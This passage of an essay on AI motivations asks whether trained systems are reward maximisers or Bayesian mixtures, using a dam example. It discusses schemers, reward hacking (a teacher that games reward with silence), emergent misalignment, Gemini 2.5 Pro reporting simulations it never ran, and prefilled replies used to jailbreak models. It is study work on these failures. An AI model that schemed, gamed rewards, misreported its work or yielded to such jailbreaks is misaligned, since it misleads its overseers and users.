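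In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan. Critics regard this as a large concession, because people and many capable systems plan with such a model. Turner also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, so the essay doesn't rule out that a trained system could too. It does establish that the training score alone isn't enough to infer that a system values reward in this way.

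*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalizes this reasoning. It considers which patterns of thought would cause the actions in training that do most to secure those patterns' influence afterwards. Mallen's follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several that would do well. Fitness-seekers want that influence for its own sake, or want one of its close causes, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and want influence as a means to it. Kludges have a mix of narrower aims that worked well in training, such as flattering the user. If there is a single best way to behave in training, all of them behave that way, and their behavior differs only later.

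If "influence" means posterior weight, the model fits a static mixture closely. The component that pushes the float down is a fitness-seeker, and the planner that forecast honestly until the sluice really mattered is a schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seekers, that the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, apply equally to seekers of other things close to reward. So even a component that plainly cares about its score may not care about reward in particular. Mallen warns that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations. A component of a static mixture can reflect too, but only in the way its program already provides for.

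### When an average is optimal

Whether a system behaves as if it were maximising a reward is a separate matter, and for some mixtures we can settle it by algebra. Suppose the system draws one component at the start and keeps it. As Alexander and colleagues proved, the mixture's expected reward is then the weighted average of its components' expected rewards. Let $V_i$ be the expected reward of component $i$, $\bar V$ that of the mixture, and $V^*$ the most that any policy could expect. Then

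$$V^*-\bar V=\sum_i w_i\,(V^*-V_i).$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every component with positive weight achieves $V^*$. The mixture is therefore optimal for a reward only if each of those components is optimal for it too.

Suppose water can leave the dam by a left or a right channel. One component of the mixture always uses the left and has 70 per cent of the weight, and the other always uses the right and has 30 per cent. If a reward favours the left channel even slightly, the second component falls short of the optimum, and so does the mixture. The mixture is optimal only for rewards that are indifferent between the channels. But a 20/80 mixture and always going left are also optimal for those rewards, so such a reward can't explain why the system goes left more often.

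A reward description can fail only slightly. If 99 per cent of the weight belongs to components that earn the maximum and the rest earn nothing, the mixture earns 99 per cent of the maximum, and "it maximises this reward" is a good approximation. It is not a good approximation for a 70/30 mixture of components with opposite aims.

The condition is stricter if the system redraws a component every day. The component that opens both gates of the left channel is optimal for getting water to flow, as is the one that opens both gates of the right channel, but only if the same component carries out its whole plan. If the right-channel component has already opened its upper gate, opening the lower gate on the left is a mistake. A system that redraws is optimal only if every component chooses optimally after any actions the others may have taken.

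### Adding a bonus for randomness

Expected reward can never make a 70/30 mixture better than everything else, because a random choice can't have a higher expected reward than the best of the options it chooses between. One common remedy is to add a bonus for randomness. If $p$ is the probability of going left, and $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the rewards for the two channels, we suppose that the system maximises

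$$p\,r_L+(1-p)\,r_R+\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the choice, which is highest at 50/50, and $\beta$ determines how much it counts. The best $p$ satisfies

$$r_L-r_R=\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.7$, the gap between the rewards has to be $0.85\beta$, so the mixture behaves exactly as if it preferred the left channel by that amount and also liked some variety.

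The reward description can fail when the weights change. Suppose the components agree about what each channel does but forecast the rain differently, and a wet week shifts their weights from 70/30 to 20/80. The gap must now be $-1.39\beta$, so under the same description the system prefers the right channel. A fixed reward could explain this shift if the week's rain had changed what the system expects each channel to achieve, but here the rain has no bearing on which channel is better. In units of $\beta$, the gap is the natural logarithm of the posterior odds. It changed by 2.23 because one component gave the week's weather about nine times the probability the other did, so the apparent change in preference reflects which component forecast the rain better.

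A reward with an entropy bonus can also fail to describe the system when the weights are constant. Suppose three planners have equal weights, and each day the system chooses which of two farms to water, out of three farms A, B and C. Each planner maximises its own reward. The first ranks the farms A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the system draws a planner each day, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. To fit these choices, the favoured farm in each pair must have a reward higher by $0.69\beta$. A's reward would then exceed B's, B's would exceed C's, and C's would exceed A's, which is impossible, so no fixed rewards for the three farms describe the system's choices.

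### Rewards that depend on the whole history

We can always escape such failures by letting the reward depend on everything that has happened. Let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the probability that the system takes action $a$ after history $h$, and define the reward as

$$r(a,h)=\beta\ln\pi(a\mid h).$$

For any policy $\pi$, the policy that maximises this reward with the entropy bonus is $\pi$ itself. For a deterministic system, we can drop the bonus and give a point each time the system takes the action its policy specifies, so a jammed sluice, for example, maximises its reward by staying jammed.

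A reward read off from the posterior odds explains very little. We must already know the policy to write it down, and it predicts nothing about the system that the policy doesn't. A reward description is informative when it is much shorter than the policy, or when it still predicts the system's actions after the weights or the circumstances change. This reward meets neither condition, but a description such as "it keeps the gauge below four metres" might meet both.

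A Markov reward, at the other extreme, depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such rewards can express. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists.

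The gates at the dam provide a small example. Suppose we want the system to open the upper and lower gates of the same channel, and don't mind which channel it is. If the reward can depend only on the day and on the gate opened that day, each two-day plan earns the sum of a Monday reward and a Tuesday reward. Therefore

$$V(\text{left, left})+V(\text{right, right})=V(\text{left, right})+V(\text{right, left}).$$

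If both consistent plans earn the maximum reward, both inconsistent plans must earn it too, so no reward of this kind can single out the two plans we want. But if Tuesday's reward can also depend on which upper gate is already open, we can award a point for a match, and then only the consistent plans earn the maximum. Whether a reward can express an aim therefore depends on what we include in the state. A mixture that draws one of these components and keeps it will always follow one of the two consistent plans, so the same limit applies to describing its behaviour with a reward.

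The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) shows that a reward can represent preferences in this way exactly when they satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and one more about time. The classical axioms require preferences to rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, and have no sudden jumps. They also require independence, meaning that if you prefer one option to another, you also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second when everything else is equal.

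The axiom about time is easiest to state without discounting. Take an event, such as a day of rain, and two possible futures. A fair toss between "rain, then the first future" and "the second future" must be as good as a fair toss between "rain, then the second future" and "the first future". Rain and each future have the same chance in both tosses, which differ only in which future follows the rain. So anyone who cares which future that is, because rain is welcome before one but ruins the other, violates the axiom unless the description of the state includes whether it has rained.

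Independence excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. An operator with one day's water and two equally deserving farms might prefer tossing a coin to giving the water to either farm. No reward that depends only on who gets the water can represent this, since the toss's expected reward can't be higher than the rewards of both its results. We could count "got the water after a fair toss" as a different result from "got the water", but that makes the reward depend on the history again.

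The theorem starts from preferences, but a mixture's preferences aren't specified, so we have to infer them from its choices before we can apply it. The three planners show how this can go wrong. If we read "chosen more often" as "preferred", the mixture prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle violates one of the theorem's axioms, even though each planner satisfies all of them.

### Where maximising and updating coincide

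In one important case, a reward maximiser and a Bayesian do exactly the same thing. Suppose a system starts with a policy $\pi_0$, and we want it to earn more reward without moving far from that policy. A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The system then maximises

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

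where $x$ is a whole course of action. The solution is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is Bayes' rule. The starting policy $\pi_0$ is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ serves as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. They consider this the better description, partly because maximising the reward without the penalty would put all the probability on the highest-reward courses of action and lose the original policy's variety.

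In the dam example, if the starting policy $\pi_0$ goes left 70 per cent of the time and the right channel earns a reward higher by $2.23\beta$, the best policy goes left 20 per cent of the time. We get the same result by drawing a channel from $\pi_0$, always accepting right, accepting left with probability 0.107, and drawing again after a rejection. Someone watching the channels can't tell whether the system maximised a penalised reward or conditioned on evidence. The bonus for randomness is the special case in which $\pi_0$ chooses every option equally often.

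Bayesian updating of the weights has the same form. Among all possible sets of weights $q$, the posterior weights are those that maximise

$$\sum_p q(p)\ln\nu_p(x)-\sum_p q(p)\ln\frac{q(p)}{w(p)}.$$

The first sum is the average log score on the record $x$, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior weights. So it is correct, and sometimes useful, to say that an update maximises a penalised score. But the update changes only the weights, and the record already exists, so the score does not depend on whether the mixture visits the steady gate tomorrow.

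The reward and inference descriptions don't always agree. Training may stop well short of the best policy, in which case the formula describes a policy the system never reached. A more basic problem arises when the world responds randomly. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting policy chooses equally often between leaving the sluice alone, for a reward of 0, and a risky release that earns 2 half the time and −4 otherwise. The release is worth −1 on average, so the best penalised policy chooses it 27 per cent of the time. If we instead apply Bayes' rule to whole histories, with the results of the release included in $x$, the release gets 79 per cent. This calculation raises the probability of good luck as well as good choices, but the system can control only its choices. The two descriptions reliably agree when $x$ contains only the system's own outputs, or when the world responds without randomness.

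### Three ideal designs

Theorists have designed several universal agents around a Solomonoff-style mixture, and they differ in where the reward enters, if it does.

| Design | What a component describes | Are the system's own actions evidence? | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | An environment | No | Maximises expected reward |
| Ortega's imitator | A whole history | No | Draws a component by weight |
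| Embedded agent | A whole history | Yes | Maximises expected reward |

Turner accepts that AIXI is an explicit reward maximiser, though he doubts that training by reward would produce anything like it. But a hostile environment that gives no reward after the first deviation from a given policy can make AIXI follow almost any such policy, if the prior gives that environment enough weight. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In their proof, rewards and rescaled total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives a weight of $1/2$ to the hostile environment and $\varepsilon/2$ to an ordinary universal mixture, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

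As long as AIXI follows the policy, the hostile environment has posterior weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these weights are about 91 and 9 per cent. A deviation earns nothing in the hostile environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. If the policy's expected value is 0.15, AIXI follows it and never learns whether deviating would earn more, although a deviation could actually earn nearly seven times as much.

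It follows from the theorem that, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within that margin of what the policy would earn in every environment. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. Their machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a code that scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions. Because the mixture includes every code equally, the agent's actions do not change what it expects during a lifetime of $m$ steps, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

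These priors are contrived. The machine behind the indifference prior, for instance, has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter note that adding a drive to explore can reduce the problem. But an observer who sees only actions can't infer the reward without assuming something about the prior. If we can choose both the reward and the prior, "it maximises expected reward" fits any policy, for much the same reason that it does when the reward can depend on the whole history.

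### Purpose without a reward

Ortega removes reward from the foundations, so he has to explain how his system could learn to act well. The system doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, and observations can't distinguish between components that predict the world equally well but act differently.

Ortega's solution is to make some of the actions visible. Suppose the dam's logbook has a blank space each evening for the night's sluice setting, and a random draw determines whether the keeper or the system fills it in. If the keeper does, the setting is an observation, and components that predicted it gain weight. When the system fills it in, its target is the setting the keeper would have written. Ortega's masking condition requires that the draw depend only on the history the system can see, not on what the keeper is about to write, and that the system be unable to tell in advance who will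 fill the space.

Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the system fills space $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the mixture's expected excess loss in predicting the keeper's setting there, in natural-log units. Since the draw is independent of the setting,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{\text{system writes}}\Delta_i\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{\text{keeper writes}}\frac{\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}\,\Delta_i\Big].$$

The keeper's settings are part of the record, so the usual log-loss bound limits the total excess loss on them to $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true process. If $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$ never exceeds $r$, the total divergence between the system's actions and their targets is at most $r\ln(1/w)$ in expectation. When the keeper's settings are predictable in principle, the same limit applies to the expected number of settings the system gets wrong. For example, if the true process takes 1,000 bits to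 describe and a fair coin decides whether the system or the keeper fills each space, the system makes at most 693 mistakes on average over all time. If the system fills nine spaces out of ten, the limit rises to about 6,200.

The keeper may follow different aims in different situations. Ortega's "preference pluralism" corollary covers the case where situations fall into a finite number of types, each with its own computable rule. One rule might be to maximise a stated reward, another to obey a safety limit first and save water second, and another to apologise to the farmers. The bound still holds because the combined rule is also computable, and the system eventually acts correctly in almost all situations, including ones it has never met. It will then look like a reward maximiser only in situations where the keeper acts like one. We could define a reward for matching the keeper, but that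 would only restate the policy.

While the weights are still spread across several hypotheses, the linearity argument also applies to the imitator's next choice. If it chooses the left channel with 70 per cent probability and the right with 30 per cent, it isn't maximising any reward that distinguishes between them. Ortega accepts this and doesn't claim that the system earns the most reward in the long run.

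He also says that the theorem is not a safety guarantee. It limits how far the system departs from what the keeper would have written, but it doesn't limit the consequences. The system would follow a reckless keeper just as closely. And if one wrong setting is enough to cause a flood, a limit of 693 doesn't rule one out.

The masking condition matters most when a component is strategic. Suppose the keeper's handwriting appears at the top of the page on nights when he is going to fill in the setting. A component could predict him perfectly on those nights and choose its own setting on the others. Its choices would never count against it, because the system's own actions aren't evidence. If the page doesn't reveal who will fill in the setting, the component has to commit before it finds out. With a fair coin, each deviation then has an even chance of reducing its weight, though the first still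 has an even chance of succeeding. Ortega also warns against selection, which would occur if the keeper filled in the easy nights and left the difficult ones to the system. Good predictions of his settings would then be weak evidence of what he would have done on the difficult nights.

Like other universal agents, the imitator is an ideal that no computer can run. Ortega notes that every computable substitute fails on some computable interaction, much as in Putnam's argument about prediction. Any method that succeeds on every process of up to $n$ bits must itself be at least about $n$ bits long.

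### A reward maximiser that predicts itself

The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* resembles Ortega's imitator in its components and AIXI in its aim. Its components are whole universes, and it updates their weights on both its own actions and what the world returns. It uses the mixture to estimate what would follow each possible action, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, rather than acting by drawing a component. The planner therefore chooses the agent's actions, which the components' action channels only predict.

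They still affect the decision, because the agent treats a possible action as evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and each runs a copy of the same system, which can save water or use it. If both systems save, each gets a reward of 0.6, and if both use it, each gets 0.2. If only one saves, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. The mixture has two equally weighted components. Each system saves with probability 0.9 in one component and 0.1 in the other.

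If the agent treats its choice as evidence, saving shifts the weights to 90/10 in favour of the first component, and the probability that the other system saves becomes 0.82. Using water shifts the weights the other way, and the probability becomes 0.18. Saving is then worth 0.82 × 0.6, or 0.49, and using is worth 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.2, or 0.34, so the agent saves. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, the weights stay equal and the other system saves with probability 0.5 either way. Saving is then worth 0.30 and using is worth 0.60, so the agent uses the water. The reward, the components and their starting weights are the same in both cases, so to predict what a reward maximiser will do, we also have to know whether it treats its own actions as evidence.

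The paper uses the evidential rule partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate in this way. The rule reflects a real connection between the two systems if they run the same code. But when an agent evaluates an unusual action, the rule also shifts weight towards components that give that action a higher probability. Suppose one component has 99.9 per cent of the weight, predicts a large reward for opening the sluice, and gives the agent a one in a million chance of opening it. A second component has the remaining 0.1 per cent, gives the agent an even chance of opening it, and predicts no reward afterwards. When the agent considers opening the sluice, conditioning on that action raises the second component's weight to 99.8 per cent, so the action seems almost worthless. The interventional update would have left the first component's weight at 99.9 per cent, so the agent would still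 expect a large reward.

This works like a dogmatic prior, except that the pessimistic component needs only a thousandth of the weight instead of half. The paper requires the mixture to give every action some probability, because the consequences of an excluded action would otherwise be undefined. A tiny probability is enough to make the calculation possible, but it doesn't make the answer sensible.

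The agent may also be unable to predict itself correctly. A planner that maximises expected reward under a universal mixture is usually harder to compute than any of the mixture's components, so the universe that contains the agent may not be among them. Wyeth and Hutter show that an agent of this general kind can then fail to learn certain sequences of actions and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restores realizability, meaning that the true universe is among the components, by giving the components access to an idealised predictor that can answer questions about programs that use it. The agent's forecasts of its own actions and of the world then converge to the truth along the path it actually takes. Because the agent never opens the sluice, its low estimate of the value of opening it can still last forever.

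## Language models read as mixtures of agents

Ortega's imitator learns from one keeper's logbook entries, while a language model learns from the writing of millions of people. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. To predict well, it has to take into account who is writing. For example, "The sluice is" will probably continue differently in an engineer's report than in a farmer's angry letter.

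On one reading, such a model holds something like a probability distribution over authors and characters, and the text so far shifts the weights. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is what comes next and $c$ is a possible character, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,x).$$

This is the usual mixture formula with characters as the components. Suppose the training text contains 99 careful dam keepers for every careless one, and the careless ones are ten times as likely to write "checked the gate from the window". The careless character has about 9 per cent of the weight after one such entry in a log, 50 per cent after two, and 91 per cent after three. The model will then probably continue the log as a careless keeper would, although its parameters have not changed.

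In 2021 Xie and colleagues used this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as Bayesian inference over hidden concepts. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus treated a text predictor as a simulator that can run many characters. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described conversation with a chatbot as role play. According to the online RLHF Book, people were soon arguing about whether anything lay behind the characters. One writer asked in 2023 whether a model might just be "a pile of masks". The essayist Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must do the acting.

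There is good reason to expect training to produce something like a mixture. If text comes from many sources, the forecaster with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, and training lowers log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and that predictor's own uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the prompt grows. The paper proves upper limits on the error that depend on the number and length of the training prompts. But these results concern forecasts, and a network could make the same forecasts as a mixture without storing a list of characters.

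A language model bases each word on the text so far, including the words it has already written. This is ordinary conditioning on its own actions, so the model should gradually settle on one character, much as the mixture at the dam settled on one component. People exploit this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. If they begin by agreeing to a harmful request, the model will often go on to help, because the opening words count as evidence for an obliging character even though the model didn't choose them.

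### Tests of Bayesian in-context learning

Any rule that gives coherent probabilities to the next symbol is a Bayesian mixture if a mixture can have just a single component, so a test of whether language models act as mixtures has to specify the components. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta and colleagues used coins with different biases as the components. The language models started with poor priors and tended to ignore explicit statements of a coin's bias, but once they saw flips, their predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the priors rather than the updating.

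For a mixture of such coins, the order of the flips shouldn't matter. But Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that order affects language models, and Kossen and colleagues found in the same year that the weight of an example depends on its position in the prompt. In 2026 Chlon and colleagues concluded that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders. These findings are evidence against a mixture of simple coins, but they are less of a problem for a mixture of authors, since what an author writes next depends on the order of what came before.

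In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested how examples in a prompt affect whether a model answers as a given persona. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and their five main personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something "you" would say. The researchers put up to 128 of these questions in the prompt, along with the persona's answers, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

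They treated this as a mixture of two components, the persona and everything else, and fitted the formula

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the persona's starting log odds, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how much the examples count. The last term represents a separate intervention, in which the researchers added a vector for the persona to the network's internal activity with strength $m$. This shifted the log odds by a constant, as a change in prior weight would. For values of $m$ left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

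If the examples were independent evidence, a strict Bayesian would have $\alpha=0$, and 100 examples would shift the log odds 100 times as far as one. The model instead discounts later examples. If $\alpha$ were one half, 100 examples would count as ten. Nobody chose this discount. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training fixes the balance between a model's prior and the evidence in its prompt, and that users cannot change it directly.

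The fit is impressive, but it uses averages over many prompts, and a curve with four free parameters can match many kinds of gradual learning. The fit supports the claim that examples shift the odds of a persona's answers predictably. It is weaker evidence that the network contains a psychopath as a separate component with its own plans, because the persona only had to answer yes or no.

In the most recent test, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models had to state their probabilities. In one task, the model had to classify an imaginary protein into one of eight classes. It received the prior, the exact probabilities of every experimental result, and the results so far, and could choose among six experiments. There were 40 runs in five invented worlds. The correct posterior had an exact formula, but by the end, five open models that answered immediately gave the true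 class at least 30 percentage points less probability on average than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

Three of these models could also reason in writing before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version of the task with no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and roughly matched the ideal.

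These results show that models can calculate a posterior, which is different from being a mixture. A statistician who applies Bayes' rule to several hypotheses on paper isn't a mixture of those hypotheses. Conversely, the mixture at the dam could update its weights perfectly without being able to report them.

In another test, which bears more directly on the mixture reading, they asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether someone could combine bets at those probabilities into a guaranteed profit. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, a guaranteed profit was possible in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule of probability. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. We would expect this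 if each conversation started from the same mixture weights and the wording of each question then shifted them differently. The results would also fit a single forecaster that is careless unless it can see its earlier answers.

### Selecting the Assistant

After pretraining a model to predict text, developers usually train it further before release so that its replies in a dialogue are helpful and harmless. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that this second stage, post-training, mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, which they call the Assistant. On their account, it is risky to attribute goals to the network but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as we might to a character in a novel.

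In the strictest version of the account, training amounts to a Bayesian update in which each example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong, but something like it would explain some strange results. Models trained to slip security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people, but not when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence of malice. Archaic bird names are evidence of a nineteenth-century writer, and a model trained to use them went on to state that the United States has 38 states.

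A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that a model that learned from insecure code and stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the account, since most people who write such code are merely badly taught. One of the post's authors replied that the code examples looked malicious rather than accidental, and that the bird names could hardly have pointed to the present day. The critic largely accepted the point about the bird names but not the one about the code, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

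Bayes' rule helps locate the disagreement. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious and always leaves a security hole, while the rest are badly taught and leave one nine times in ten. One insecure example hardly changes the odds that the programmer is malicious, but 100 in a row multiply them by $(1/0.9)^{100}$, or about 38,000, which gives the malicious character 97 per cent of the weight. If the badly taught programmers also leave a hole every time, the weights never change. The account therefore predicts either result, depending on figures that nobody in the exchange had measured.

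Evidence from inside networks is less open to interpretation. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

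They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On what they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and every aim belongs to a character. On the opposite view, the network is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction) that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the router view, which lies between these two, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks.

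Their example of a router has two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers want a knowledgeable model that denies knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Training could produce an Alice who lies, or a switch that brings in Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, Alice never gets the question and Bob honestly doesn't know the answer, so the system reliably deceives its users although neither character deceives anyone. Similarly, the mixture of two lever-pullers seemed to want low water, although neither of them did.

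### Rewarding a system that imitates

Post-training often uses rewards, which can bring out behaviour that no author of the training text would show. A common precaution is a KL penalty for moving away from the original text predictor, meant to stop the system from doing anything the people it imitates wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this precaution is unreliable if the predictor is a good Bayesian.

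A system can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a dam keeper never opens the sluice while a crew is working below the dam. An imitator that has seen only a finite log of the keeper's actions can't be sure of this, so it gives opening the sluice a probability of 1 per cent. A system that exactly copies the imitator therefore opens the sluice 1 per cent of the time. It has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the keeper, because it sometimes does something the keeper would never do.

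Their main theorem concerns a Solomonoff-style mixture $\xi$ that has learned from a record of trusted people's actions. Let $U_m$ be a utility function with values between 0 and 1 over histories of $m$ steps, such as the total reward after rescaling. Let $V^{\pi}_{\xi,U_m}(x)$ be the utility that policy $\pi$ can expect after history $x$, according to the mixture's forecasts of the world, and let $V^{*}_{\xi,U_m}(x)$ be the most that any policy can expect. $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Now let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and happens at this point. Then for every $v$ below $V^{*}_{\xi,U_m}(x)$, there is a policy $\pi$ with

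$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,U_m}(x)>v\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U_m)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big)}{\log 2}.$$

The constant $d$ is the length of some fixed code for searching through policies and applying Bayes' rule. With logarithms to base 2, the divisor is 1 and the numerator, which we call $\Delta$, is a number of bits. The KL term covers every remaining action up to step $m$, under whichever observations make the term largest.

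When something simple happens for the first time, some policy achieves almost the highest possible utility with a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the run or depend on how well the trusted people behaved.

The proof uses a familiar kind of strategic hypothesis. Each component is paired with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The twin's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. This ratio still holds when $E$ happens because both have made the same forecasts. The twins together therefore have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight at that point.

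Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 (an invented figure) and the twins hold a millionth of the weight. An imitator that drew one component and kept it would follow a twin in about one run in a million. A reward maximiser can instead take the first action that only the twins predict, for a penalty of 20 bits. Updating on that action moves nearly all the imitator's weight to the twins, so the rest of their plan adds almost no further penalty. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, a large enough reward can outweigh a prior of one in a million.

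More training data helps only by making the remaining first-time events more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation, another common measure of distance, works even less well, because only actions that maximise expected utility then become more likely, even if the system stays close to a perfect copy of the trusted people.

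The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Whether the policy is dangerous also depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that getting nearly the maximum reward would require doing something unacceptable, such as taking control of the reward.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. The text predictor Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits),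 rather than a penalty for each token. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its trained teacher earned much less reward than the others.

The teachers learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Starting a silence used most of the budget because Mixtral gave it a low probability. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, though, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could also switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode.

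A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}$ is about 22,000). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The trained teacher had therefore probably moved further from real people than from the imitator. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it usually preferred the one from the teacher with less training for reward.

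| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

With a total budget of 10 nats, silence was about as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more frequent, even though longer episodes allow less divergence per token. After using some of the budget to switch, the teacher had more time to benefit in a longer episode. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

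The experiment confirms only part of the argument. The theorem relies on "find the policy with the most reward" being a short instruction. Silence is simple too, but not because it earns the most reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this step. They also point out that the theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the failure they predict. They defend studying the ideal by arguing that a problem with perfectly careful Bayesian reasoning should make us wary of systems that come closer to it.

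### A more cautious imitator

Their proposed alternative is to keep the system close to the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any heavily weighted component gives it. Call this imitator $\nu_\alpha$ and the true model of the keeper $\mu$. As long as $\mu$ is among the components that pass the threshold, $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than $\mu$ does, and so

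$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

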